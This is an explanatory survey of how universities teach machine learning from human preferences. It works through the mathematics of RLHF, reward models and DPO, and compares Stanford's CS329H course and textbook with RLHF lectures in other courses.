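# University Courses and Open Lecture Notes on Machine Learning from Human Preferences

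## How models are trained on human preferences

Machine learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of which option is better. Engineers use these judgements in place of a goal that they cannot easily write down. The best-known application is chatbots, where developers take a model that continues text and train it on many thousands of judgements to give answers that people prefer. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent computer science. Both universities and working engineers now teach RLHF, and they sometimes emphasise different parts.

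### Goals that are easier to judge than to write down

Developers improve a machine-learning system by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise some measure of success. The measure is obvious for a chess program, but some qualities are hard to capture in data or in a formula. Koyejo's *Section 1*, the opening slides of a Stanford course on preferences, gives being funny as an example. Most people can still tell which of two jokes is funnier.

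Lambert writes that people and language models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. He offers this as an intuition, not a measurement, and it has limits, because a rater who cannot follow a proof cannot judge it. Developers also do not need human preferences when a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that comes with tests. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

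The training data consists of comparisons, in each of which one person (the rater) judges which of two outputs is better. Lambert's example in the lecture is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he got in February 2025 by sending the same request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT. A rater reads both poems and picks one. The dataset stores the request (the prompt), the poem the rater picked and the one they rejected.

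A comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, so the winner may still be a bad answer. Lambert points out that developers can train on a well-judged pair even if both answers are wrong. Some developers ask raters for more detail. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training. Raters can also score each output by itself, say from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any such ratings as supplementary data.

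### The procedure, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented the classic version of RLHF and introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Lambert describes the paper's recipe as the widely accepted one around the time ChatGPT came out.

Training on human preferences starts with a pretrained model, which developers have trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of web text. Given a question, this model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

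The developers then gather examples of good answers, mostly by human writers, and train the model to imitate them. In the classic recipe, about 10,000 examples are enough to teach the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. The resulting model is the starting point for the later steps. The developers also keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, to measure later changes against. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

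Next, the model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. The InstructGPT researchers used about 33,000 prompts for this step. Developers try to show raters outputs from the model they are training or a closely related one. Different models write differently, and Lambert reports that comparisons between the outputs of unrelated models are less effective for training.

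The next step requires scores for far more outputs than any group of raters could read, so the developers train a second model, called the reward model, to substitute for the raters. It begins as a copy of the model trained to imitate good answers. It takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a single number.

### From comparisons to scores

No rater ever supplies such a number. The developers have to infer the scores from wins and losses, and for that they need an assumption about how scores and choices are connected. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had a language model to train. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

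P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is the constant 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so a rater prefers A with probability 73% and B with probability 27%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 also give 73%. A single score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

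Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each comparison in the dataset, developers use the current scores to compute the probability of the choice the rater made, then adjust the reward model's parameters to raise that probability. The loss they minimize is the negative logarithm of the probability. If A has a score of 1 and B has a score of 0, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. The correction to the two scores is proportional to the probability of the choice the rater did not make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so an unexpected choice moves the scores almost three times as far as an expected one. If many raters compare the same two outputs and 73 out of 100 pick A, the corrections cancel out once A's score is 1 higher than B's.

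The reward model is a neural network, so unlike a table of raters' votes, it can score outputs that the raters haven't read. It bases these scores on features the new outputs share with the old ones. The scores may be wrong, and the formula itself rests on assumptions about the raters, including that one number per output is enough to predict their choices.

### Optimizing the policy

The last step, reinforcement learning, gives the procedure its name. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and its developers adjust it to make the actions that earned a high reward more likely. Lambert explains how RLHF differs from a standard problem, in which the reward is a fixed part of the environment and each action changes the situation for the next one. His example of a standard problem is a thermostat that switches a heater on and off. In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned model,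 each episode consists of one prompt and one complete answer, and the reward applies to the answer as a whole.

The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model assigns it a score, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers with high scores become more probable. This process repeats with other prompts. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this training.

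A reward model is most reliable on text like the text that raters compared. If nothing keeps the policy close to such text, it may produce answers that score highly but that no rater would pick. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) measured the trade-off between reward and naturalness on a small model of 124 million parameters, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The further they let the policy move from its starting point, the higher the reward rose and the less natural the text became.

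Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy. The full objective is to maximize

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over outputs that the policy generates, of the logarithm of a ratio, the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The developers set the number β, which determines how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy.

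A prompt with only two possible answers illustrates the effect of β. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer 50% of the time, and the reward model scores the first 1 and the second 0. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the first answer. With the penalty, it gives that answer 52% of the time at β = 10, 73% at β = 1, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. A small β therefore has almost the same effect as no penalty, which is harmful only if the scores are wrong.

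The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't fix the model itself. Developers train the reward model to predict raters' choices, but even when it predicts them well, a policy optimized against it can perform badly. Lambert treats this mismatch as a recurring problem of the method and calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the last two steps by training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It does this by algebraically rearranging the same objective.

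### From simulated robots to one stage among several

RLHF predates the chatbots that made it famous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people without special expertise to compare pairs of short clips showing the behaviour of a simulated robot or a program playing Atari games. The learning system had no access to the true reward function. It solved the tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment, and it learned new and complex behaviours from about an hour of human time. A reward model is practical because it scores the rest of the interactions, so people have to judge only a small fraction of them.

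Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models, with mixed results. It worked with very little data for continuing a text in a given style, such as a cheerful one. For summarization, they described the resulting models as essentially "smart copiers".

Preference training is now one of several stages in what developers call post-training, all the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Recipes still vary a great deal between laboratories, and Lambert describes several in the 2026 web edition of his book. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that he worked on, has a stage of imitation with about a million examples, a stage of preference training with about a million pairs, and a short stage of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can verify. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek put most of the effort into verifiable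 problems and added reward models for general preferences in the final stage to polish the result. Several developers have since begun to train specialist models and merge their skills into one model. DeepSeek V4 draws on more than ten such specialists.

Many new teams use judgements from AI models instead of human comparisons, which are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown.

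### Three kinds of teaching material

Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) devotes only one of its eighteen autumn sessions to RLHF and one to DPO. Much of the rest of the course deals with how people choose, how to question them efficiently and how to combine their answers. The course has an open textbook, Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo.

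Other students learn about RLHF in one or two lectures of a broader course, usually on deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) or natural language processing. The lecturer has perhaps eighty minutes to cover it.

Other texts are practitioner guides, whose main purpose is to help people train models. Lambert's book, for example, follows the order of the training recipe and comes with code, sample outputs from models at different stages of training, and recorded lectures. Lambert wants it to be a "one-stop shop" for the basic concepts of post-training. Its lectures make it resemble a course, and the Stanford textbook also has a recommended path for practitioners, so a text counts as a guide because of its main purpose, regardless of publisher or format.

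Readers of any of these materials can expect to learn some version of the procedure above. Following it means taking a position on three older problems. The Bradley–Terry formula is one of several choice models, which are mathematical accounts of how preferences give rise to choices. Someone also has to decide which raters to ask and which pairs to show them, which is the problem of elicitation. And the reward model gives each output a single score even where raters disagree, which is a kind of aggregation, or combining several people's preferences into one. What does each kind of material teach about choice models, elicitation and aggregation, and what does a student who reads only one kind miss?

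## Stanford's CS329H and its open textbook

CS329H is a graduate computer science course at Stanford that spends a full quarter, about ten weeks, on learning from human preferences. Sanmi Koyejo first taught it in autumn 2023 as a seminar in which students presented papers and wrote the notes. It has since become a lecture course with exams and its own textbook, and has added and dropped several subjects.

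### From seminar to lecture course

The 2023 edition met nineteen times, according to Stanford's schedule. Three meetings were ordinary lectures, and guests led eight. In seven others, groups of students presented research papers on subjects such as human biases, active learning (letting the algorithm choose its next question) and bandits (algorithms that find the best option by trying several). The last was a poster session.

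In *Introduction*, the slides for the first lecture, Koyejo (2023) told students to expect breadth more than depth and listed ten guests. Jonathan Levav and S. Christian Wheeler, from marketing, joined Noah Goodman, from psychology, for a conversation. Dorsa Sadigh spoke about robotics, and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind about human–computer interaction. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Jason Hartline each took a session on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by answering truthfully. One of the readings for Syrgkanis's session was Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", a way of rewarding honest opinions when nobody can check them. Developers have the same difficulty when they ask a rater which of two jokes is funnier. Nathan Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, gave the only session on RLHF for language models, a week before the poster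 session.

Each student also worked in groups to write up two sessions, one they had presented and one given by a guest. The notes went through a kind of peer review. For the 2 October lecture on preference models, the draft was due on 16 October, the feedback a week later, and the scribes' rebuttal a week after that. Presentations and notes made up 40% of the grade, a project 50%, and feedback on other students' work 10%.

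In 2024 the staff did much more of the teaching. Stanford's schedule for that autumn lists ten staff sessions, seven guests, two student-led discussions and a project fair. Four homeworks replaced the scribe notes. The lectures covered individuals and groups separately. The first part of the course had two lectures on how one person chooses, then one on combining many people's preferences using game theory and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other group decisions. The second part had four lectures on learning what a person prefers, then one on mechanism design for groups. The guests included Colin Megill of Polis, an online tool that large groups use to find points of agreement.

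Stanford's 2023 slides on choice models and its 2024 *Choice Model P1* share most of their content, including the worked examples. No session title in 2024 mentions RLHF or DPO, although ChatGPT had been out for almost two years. A guest may have covered them, since the schedule lists the guests' names but not their topics.

The course almost certainly ran in 2025 too. In May 2026, Stanford's catalogue listed CS329H among Koyejo's autumn courses, which suggests he taught it in autumn 2025. Sang Truong, who taught the 2024 edition with him, lists himself on Stanford's *Services* page as a teaching fellow from 2023 to 2026, without a gap. Truong is therefore on the staff again in 2026, and Koyejo probably still leads the course. Any difference between the 2024 and 2026 schedules may date from either the 2025 or the 2026 edition.

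For autumn 2026 Stanford University describes the subject as "assembled from six fields that rarely talk". The course has eighteen sessions of eighty minutes. An introduction and a summary frame five units:

- Foundation (three sessions) covers the Bradley–Terry model, the wider family of random utility models, and factor models, which describe people's differing tastes with a few hidden variables.
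- Learning (six sessions) starts with two sessions on estimating a choice model from data and one on choosing informative questions. RLHF, DPO and the questioning of raters about language models then take one session each.
- Action (three sessions) is about systems that act while they are still learning what a person wants. It includes assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose goal it doesn't know.
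- Inversion (two sessions) deals with choices that misstate preferences, for example because an answer's style sways the rater or because people can't work out which option is best for them.
- Aggregation (two sessions) has one session on impossibility theorems about voting and one on fairness and on pooling information from many people.

The seven guest contributors include Andreas Haupt, who co-wrote the textbook with Koyejo and Truong, and Erdem Bıyık, whose work on teaching robots from comparisons was on the 2023 reading list.

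### What the course gained and lost

The table counts sessions by their titles. It leaves out the 2024 guests and a few sessions that fit no row.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice models | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimating choice models from data | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Deciding which questions to ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bandits, Bayesian optimization, assistance games | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| RLHF for language models, DPO | 1 | 0 | 2 |
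| Biases and other gaps between choices and preferences | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Social choice and fairness | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mechanism design | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-centred design and human–computer interaction | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In 2023, when DPO was new, the course listed it only as an additional reading for the lecture on preference models. It now has its own session, right after RLHF, and the two methods together get as much time as Aggregation.

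Some of the growth is in areas Koyejo had called neglected in his first lecture. He said that machine learning researchers had done little work on aggregation, although economists had done a great deal. He also said that researchers in robotics and active learning chose their questions carefully while those working on language paid less attention to this choice, and he asked whether that mattered. By 2026 the course had two sessions on aggregation and one on choosing questions for language models.

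Mechanism design went from two sessions to one and then disappeared from the session titles. The session on impossibility theorems still covers part of the subject, including the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voters who gain by misreporting their preferences. That theorem is a negative result, whereas the guest lecturers in 2023 also taught ways to encourage honest answers. A student in 2026 can still find some of these methods in the textbook.

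The 2026 schedule also has less about the people who supply the comparisons. In 2023, Koyejo warned that labelling often depends on low-cost labour and may harm some workers psychologically, and Diyi Yang's guest session on ethics included a reading on whether crowdsourcing is a modern form of exploitation. No title in the 2026 schedule refers to raters' working conditions, though students whose projects involve human participants must discuss the ethics in a short statement.

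### Exams return

Koyejo's 2023 slides listed "No homework, no exams". Three years later, exams make up half the grade. Three 15-minute closed-book quizzes together count for 30%, each with about eight multiple-choice and three short-answer questions. Two 12-minute oral exams count for another 20%.

The other half comes from a project, which students do alone, in pairs or in threes. They first hand in a pre-analysis plan, which contains everything except the experiments: the motivation, a review of at least three papers, the methods and a timetable. In medicine and economics, researchers register such plans so that they cannot pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results. Stanford gives a more practical reason, namely that students get feedback before the demanding work begins. A month later, they submit a paper of up to eight pages in the format of the machine-learning conference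 NeurIPS, with code that must reproduce every figure and table. Formatting the two documents correctly is worth 10% of the course grade, as much as one of the oral exams.

Students also have eight weekly 15-minute interviews with an AI system. The interviews earn no marks, but missing three lowers the final grade by half a grade, and missing five lowers it by a full grade. Absences from lectures are penalized similarly from the fourth week on, and a student with ten unexcused absences fails the course. Each student at a lecture receives a ticket with a unique code to submit online. If two students submit the same code, neither gets credit.

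Students may use any generative AI tool for the project. They must add three 150-word statements, one on how they dealt with plagiarism, bias and errors, one on how they used AI, and one on the possible impact of the work. Students who leave out any of these lose 10% of the course grade. The staff will not use generative AI for grading but may use it to give feedback.

Exams probably came back because a student can now use AI tools to produce a decent report and working code without understanding either. There seems to be no published study of what students learn in CS329H or whether its AI interviews help them. The nearest evidence comes from an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026, *Explain Your Code*) had an AI system examine 247 students orally on programs they had submitted for three exercises, in 546 sittings overall. Nearly all the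 programs did so well on automated tests that the results barely distinguished the students. The oral scores varied, with no clear relation to the quality of the same student's code (rank correlation −0.07, 95% interval −0.21 to 0.06), but they rose with the student's average grade across the degree (0.42, interval 0.29 to 0.52).

An AI examiner can therefore detect differences between students that are not visible in their code. It is harder to tell from a correlation with grades whether those differences are in understanding of the program or in general academic ability. Sarne and colleagues also used their system to score students, whereas Stanford only checks that students complete the interviews. Students in the study were sceptical of the AI examiner at first and rated it more favourably after two sittings, a finding that may apply more easily to Stanford's course.

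### What outsiders can see

Stanford records CS329H lectures and posts them on Canvas for enrolled students. The university may reuse the recordings in its other courses. Auditors need the instructor's approval to see class materials. No edition appears to have public recordings, so people outside Stanford have to learn from the slides and the textbook.

Stanford's index for 2024 links to seven sets of slides: the introduction, two on choice models, and one each on active learning, metric elicitation, dueling bandits and preferential Bayesian optimization. Metric elicitation, a subject of Koyejo's research, means using people's comparisons to find out which measure of performance they want a classifier to meet. Dueling bandits and preferential Bayesian optimization are methods of searching for the best option by asking which of two is better. The index has no slides from that year's lectures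 on social choice, mechanism design or human-centred design, so someone who studies only the slides will learn very little about groups as opposed to individuals. The staff plan to add slides for 2026 as the quarter goes on.

### A textbook from class notes

The gap is smaller in the textbook, which grew out of the lecture notes of 2023 and 2024. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, who dated the preface May 2025, thank 25 people for early contributions and feedback. Haupt, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, brought different training to the project, with degrees in mathematics, economics and computer science. According to Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, he works mainly with microeconomics, mechanism design and reinforcement learning.

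The book has three parts. The first, Foundations, is a single chapter on kinds of comparison data and on choice models. Its central theme is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Under IIA, a model of ten options needs only ten scores, whereas a fully general model would need a probability for each of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings. The chapter also covers how the assumption fails when people's tastes differ.

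The second part, Learning, has three chapters. Chapter 2 covers methods for estimating scores from comparisons, including the Elo ratings used in chess, which it equates with a standard training method for the Bradley–Terry model. After each game, the players' ratings change by the same rule that corrects a reward model's scores after a comparison. Chapter 3 covers which comparisons are most informative, with applications to robot movements and DPO. Chapter 4 is about making decisions while preferences are still uncertain, including bandits and cooperation between people and machines.

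In the third part, Society, Chapter 5 is about disagreement between people. It covers the impossibility theorems, mechanism design and a case study of Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts. Chapter 6 is about whose preferences should count. In Stanford's *Conclusion*, Chapter 7, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo call this question a distinctive feature of the book. They argue that technical choices carry value judgements. One of their examples is that if existing data define the reference policy, the training objective inherits any inequities in the data.

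The book differs from the course in having no chapter that corresponds to the Inversion unit and none devoted to RLHF. Its last chapter does list preferences that vary with mental load, time pressure and framing among the open problems. The section on the foundations of reinforcement learning is optional, and someone who wants to run RLHF will need another text. The book focuses on the assumptions behind RLHF. According to its notes for instructors, the boxed warnings about those assumptions should be treated as "first-class content", but the sections on alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model can be skipped. A class that skips them will hear that the model can fail but may not learn what to use instead.

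The textbook has exercises at three levels of difficulty in every chapter, along with Python code examples and sample datasets. Stanford's *Teaching Materials* adds slides for the introduction and Chapters 1 to 6. Some decks include a timed plan. The Chapter 2 slides, for example, allot twenty minutes to the most common estimation method, twenty to Bayesian methods and ten to comparing them. Only Chapters 1 to 4 have longer problem sets, so an instructor who wants one on aggregation or fairness has to write it.

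### Four ways to read it

Stanford University suggests a ten-week timetable for the whole book, with eight weeks on Chapters 1 to 4 and one each on aggregation and fairness. There are four routes for shorter or more specialised courses.

| Route | Chapters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Applied AI | 1, 2, 4 | Elicitation, aggregation, fairness |
| Discrete choice and economics | 1 (skimmed), 2, 4 | Elicitation, aggregation, fairness |
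| Deep learning | 2, 3, 4 | Aggregation, fairness |
| Computation and society | 1, 5, 6 | Estimation, elicitation, decisions |

Discrete choice is the field, mostly within economics, that models how people choose from a small set of options, such as ways to get to work. Chapter 1 is officially part of every route, but the deep learning route lists only Chapters 2 to 4, presumably because its readers can learn what they need as they go.

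The applied route, meant for practitioners, skips the question of which comparisons to collect. This is odd because practitioners may have to pay for the comparisons, and Truong, Haupt and Koyejo write in the concluding chapter that human feedback is too expensive to collect naively. The route also omits everything about raters who disagree. The same chapter describes fairness constraints, evaluation by subgroup and the involvement of users as "not add-ons but essential components", yet three of the four routes omit the chapter on fairness.

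The routes also separate related results. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo encourage instructors to point out connections between chapters, and give three examples. One is the link between Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model, which connects Chapters 1 and 2 and is included in the first two routes. Another is that DPO implicitly optimizes the Borda score, a measure of how often an option beats its rivals. This connects Chapter 2, on estimation, to Chapter 5, on aggregation, but no route contains both. The third is a mathematical tool, Fisher information, which Chapter 3 uses to choose questions and Chapter 6 uses to check whether a system treats groups fairly. No route contains both of those chapters either.

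A practitioner with time for one more chapter would get the most from Chapter 5, because it explains what DPO does with conflicting judgements, which anyone who trains a model on more than one rater will have. Readers who control how the data are collected also have good reason to read Chapter 3.

Stanford offers the materials for others to adapt to courses with different lengths and emphases. The book's home page gives a citation but no licence, so it is unclear how far other universities may copy or alter the text. There is no published evidence so far that any other university teaches from it.

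## The RLHF lecture in deep reinforcement learning and language courses

Four other Stanford courses teach RLHF in a lecture or two. CS224R and CS234 are about reinforcement learning, CS224N is about language processing, and in CS336 students build a language model from scratch. Three of the four share much of the lecture. In *The Post-Training Frontier*, Sharma (2026) adapted slides from CS224N for CS224R. In *Lecture 8*, Brunskill (2026) borrowed slides for CS234 that Tatsu Hashimoto had used in CS224N. In *Lecture 7*, the current CS224N lecture, Yang (2026) uses the same running example as the other two, summaries of a news report about an earthquake near San Francisco. Anything missing from the CS224N slides is therefore likely to be missing from the other two courses.

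Courses elsewhere spend similar amounts of time on RLHF. McGill's winter 2026 reinforcement learning course covered RLHF and an introduction to language models in one session. Tong Zhang's short course on post-training has three lectures, one of them on RLHF, according to IRDTA's summer school programme, *DeepLearn 2026* (2026).

### Sessions, derivations and homework

The table shows the newest public editions, along with CSE 599J1, a University of Washington course on social reinforcement learning. The session counts for CS224R and CS234 come from Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the draft schedule in Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics*. The counts for CS336 and CSE 599J1 come from Stanford and University of Washington schedules that list session titles but no derivations. The "best policy" is the one that maximizes the average score minus the penalty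 for distance from the reference policy.

| Course | Sessions on human preferences | Derived | Only stated | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS224R, spring 2026 | 1, after 1 on reward learning | Policy gradient, DPO loss | Best policy | Three homeworks; optional project on reinforcement learning for a language model |
| CS234, winter 2026 | Part of 1 | DPO loss | Best policy, with a blank slide for a proof | Includes the basics of RLHF training |
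| CS224N, winter 2026 | 1 | Policy gradient, DPO loss | Best policy, PPO objective | No preference assignment on the slides |
| CS336, spring 2026 | 1 | Titles only | Titles only | Reinforcement learning on maths problems; DPO optional |
| CSE 599J1, autumn 2025 | 4 | Titles only | Titles only | Paper reflections, a presentation, a project, peer reviews |

Yang's lecture plan allots 15 minutes to imitating good answers, 20 to RLHF, 5 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 5 to the limits of reward models, and 25 to DPO. The last 5 minutes cover where the comparisons come from, including whether people or AI models supply them. Brunskill's schedule is tighter. Her lecture came just before the midterm, and its outline listed "Imitation Learning and RLHF and maybe DPO".

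It is unclear how much of CS 285, Berkeley's deep reinforcement learning course, covers RLHF. According to *CS285*, an undated entry in the independent course guide csdiy.wiki, students implement and compare classical models in five programming projects.

CSE 599J1, taught by Natasha Jaques, spends more time on RLHF and begins with post-training. The tentative schedule for autumn 2025 has three RLHF sessions in the first two weeks: an introduction, a discussion and a lecture on personalized RLHF. In personalized RLHF, which the Stanford slides don't cover, the score depends on the rater as well as the answer, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. A fourth session, two weeks later, is about robots that learn from human feedback. It follows a lecture on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's goal from their actions.

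On about half the class days, Jaques lectures for 50 minutes and then takes questions. On the others, students present papers for ten minutes each and discuss them in groups. According to the University of Washington's *CSE 599J1*, students also write 300 words on a paper for each discussion class and review three classmates' projects. Jaques told anyone who didn't plan to read the papers to give up their place to one of the 55 other students petitioning to join. The format is similar to that of the 2023 edition of CS329H. There are no problem sets, so a student whose project is on another subject could finish the course without deriving or programming DPO.

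### How a policy learns from a score

Sharma and Yang both spend several slides on the policy gradient, the basic method for making a policy earn more reward. If π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and r(y) is that answer's score, then the average score is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible answers. To raise the average, developers need its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases it fastest. But there are far too many answers to add up, and the score may come from a person or a program, neither of which can be differentiated.

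The solution is an identity from calculus. The gradient of log π(y) equals the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y), so

Σ r(y) × gradient of π(y) = Σ π(y) × r(y) × gradient of log π(y)

The left-hand side is the gradient that the developers need. The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy generates, so they can estimate it from a sample. They never differentiate the score, which only determines how far and in which direction each answer moves the parameters.

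Estimates from small samples are noisy, and one bad update can spoil a policy. Yang therefore adds proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, which limits how far the policy moves in each update. In her example the limit is 0.2, so the objective stops increasing once a better-than-expected answer becomes 1.2 times as probable as it was before the update, or once a worse-than-expected one falls to 0.8 times its earlier probability.

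Sharma's slides list the practical drawbacks of this approach. Generating fresh answers during training is slow. Developers also have to train an additional model to estimate the expected reward and tune settings that can heavily affect the results.

### The best policy under the penalty

The policy gradient improves a policy step by step. With the penalty for distance from the reference policy, there is also an exact formula for where the steps should end. Write ref(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference policy and exp(x) for e^x. The objective for one prompt is to maximize

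Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β × Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression in round brackets looks like a probability distribution, but its values need not add up to 1. Dividing each value by their total corrects this. Call the total Z and the resulting distribution "best":

Z = Σ ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

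best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In these terms, the objective is

−β × KL(π ‖ best) + β × log Z

The policy has no effect on Z. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π(y) = best(y) for every answer.

The earlier prompt has two equally likely answers that score 1 and 0. If β is 0.5, the better answer has weight 0.5 × e^2, or about 3.69, and the other has weight 0.5 × e^0, or 0.5. Z is their total, 4.19. The best policy gives the better answer with probability 3.69/4.19, or 88%, and the other with probability 12%. Its average score is 0.88, and subtracting the penalty of 0.16 leaves 0.72. Always giving the better answer would score 1, but subtracting the penalty of 0.35 would leave 0.65. Keeping the reference policy would leave 0.50.

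The result of the formula also depends strongly on the reference policy. An answer with probability zero under that policy stays at zero, whatever its score. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and scores 1, while every other answer scores 0. At β = 0.5 its probability rises to about seven in a million, and at β = 0.1 to about 2%. Unless β is very small, preference training mostly changes how often a model gives answers that it already gave fairly often.

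Sharma and Yang put the formula on a slide without a proof. Brunskill attributes it to earlier work and follows it with an empty slide titled "Closed-Form Optimal Policy", probably so she could prove it in class. The proof is short, and students who don't see it may mistake the formula, which follows exactly from the objective, for an approximation or a design choice.

### From the best policy to DPO

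Developers cannot simply compute the best policy and use it, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by using the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β × log[best(y) / ref(y)] + β × log Z

In the example, the formula recovers the original scores of 1 for the better answer (0.28 + 0.72) and 0 for the other (−0.72 + 0.72). The formula still contains Z, but Z is the same for both answers because it depends only on the prompt.

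The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Write w for the answer that the rater picked, l for the one the rater rejected, and σ for the logistic function. Then

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l))

Inserting the expression for the score puts β × log Z into both r(w) and r(l), and the subtraction removes it:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(β × log[best(w) / ref(w)] − β × log[best(l) / ref(l)])

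In the example, the difference is 0.28 − (−0.72) = 1, which gives 73%. Z cancels only if both answers respond to the same prompt, since each prompt has its own Z.

Developers don't have the best policy, so they put the policy that they are training in its place. This is legitimate because any policy that gives every answer some probability is the best one for some set of scores, namely β × log[π(y)/ref(y)]. The policy thus doubles as a reward model. The DPO loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice:

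loss = −log σ(β × log[π(w) / ref(w)] − β × log[π(l) / ref(l)])

The loss uses only the probabilities that the two models assign to stored answers, so developers can minimize it by ordinary supervised training, without generating new answers. Sharma describes the loss as a "simple classification loss".

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69 for every comparison. If 73 of 100 raters pick the better answer in the example, training settles on a policy that gives that answer 88% of the time. The policy favors the answer more strongly than the raters do because β is below 1, and at β = 1 the two percentages would match.

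### What the derivation takes for granted

The formula r(y) doesn't include the rater, so it assumes that everyone who supplied comparisons shares one set of scores. Sharma and Yang introduce the score as "a human reward", and Brunskill writes of a human and what "she" prefers. None of them mentions at this point that there may be many raters with different tastes. The Bradley–Terry model treats 73 people who always pick A and 27 who always pick B the same as 100 people who each pick A with probability 73%.

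All three lecturers name the Bradley–Terry model, but only Brunskill presents it as one possible assumption. She explains that infinitely many reward functions fit the same expert behaviour, then introduces Bradley–Terry as "a particular structural model". She also notes that under the model, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. Even consistent raters violate the model if their choices don't fit this pattern.

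Brunskill then defines three kinds of winner. A Condorcet winner beats every other option in more than half of comparisons. A Copeland winner has the best record of pairwise victories minus defeats, and a Borda winner has the highest expected score against the others. Her definition of a Borda winner is ambiguous because it also counts winning more than half the time as a full victory, which would make the Borda and Copeland winners the same. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the option with the highest score wins by all three definitions, so the distinctions matter only when the model does not hold. The later DPO slides return to Bradley–Terry without mentioning these distinctions.

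The derivation also needs the comparisons to cover the possible answers. Suppose the example has a third answer, C, the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and raters compare only A and B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A 88% of the time, B 12% and C never has the same loss as one that gives A 0.88% of the time, B 0.12% and C 99%. In practice, training starts at the reference policy and may not move that far from it, but the loss doesn't prevent this. RLHF with a reward model has some protection because the reward model scores C, though perhaps badly, and the penalty applies to whatever the policy generates.

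Having too few comparisons causes a related problem. If A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of β. This can happen when only three raters compare the two and all happen to pick A, even if a fourth would have picked B.

None of the three slide decks lists coverage as a condition. Sharma comes closest when he writes that DPO "does not leverage online data", meaning it learns from stored comparisons rather than from new answers generated by the policy being trained.

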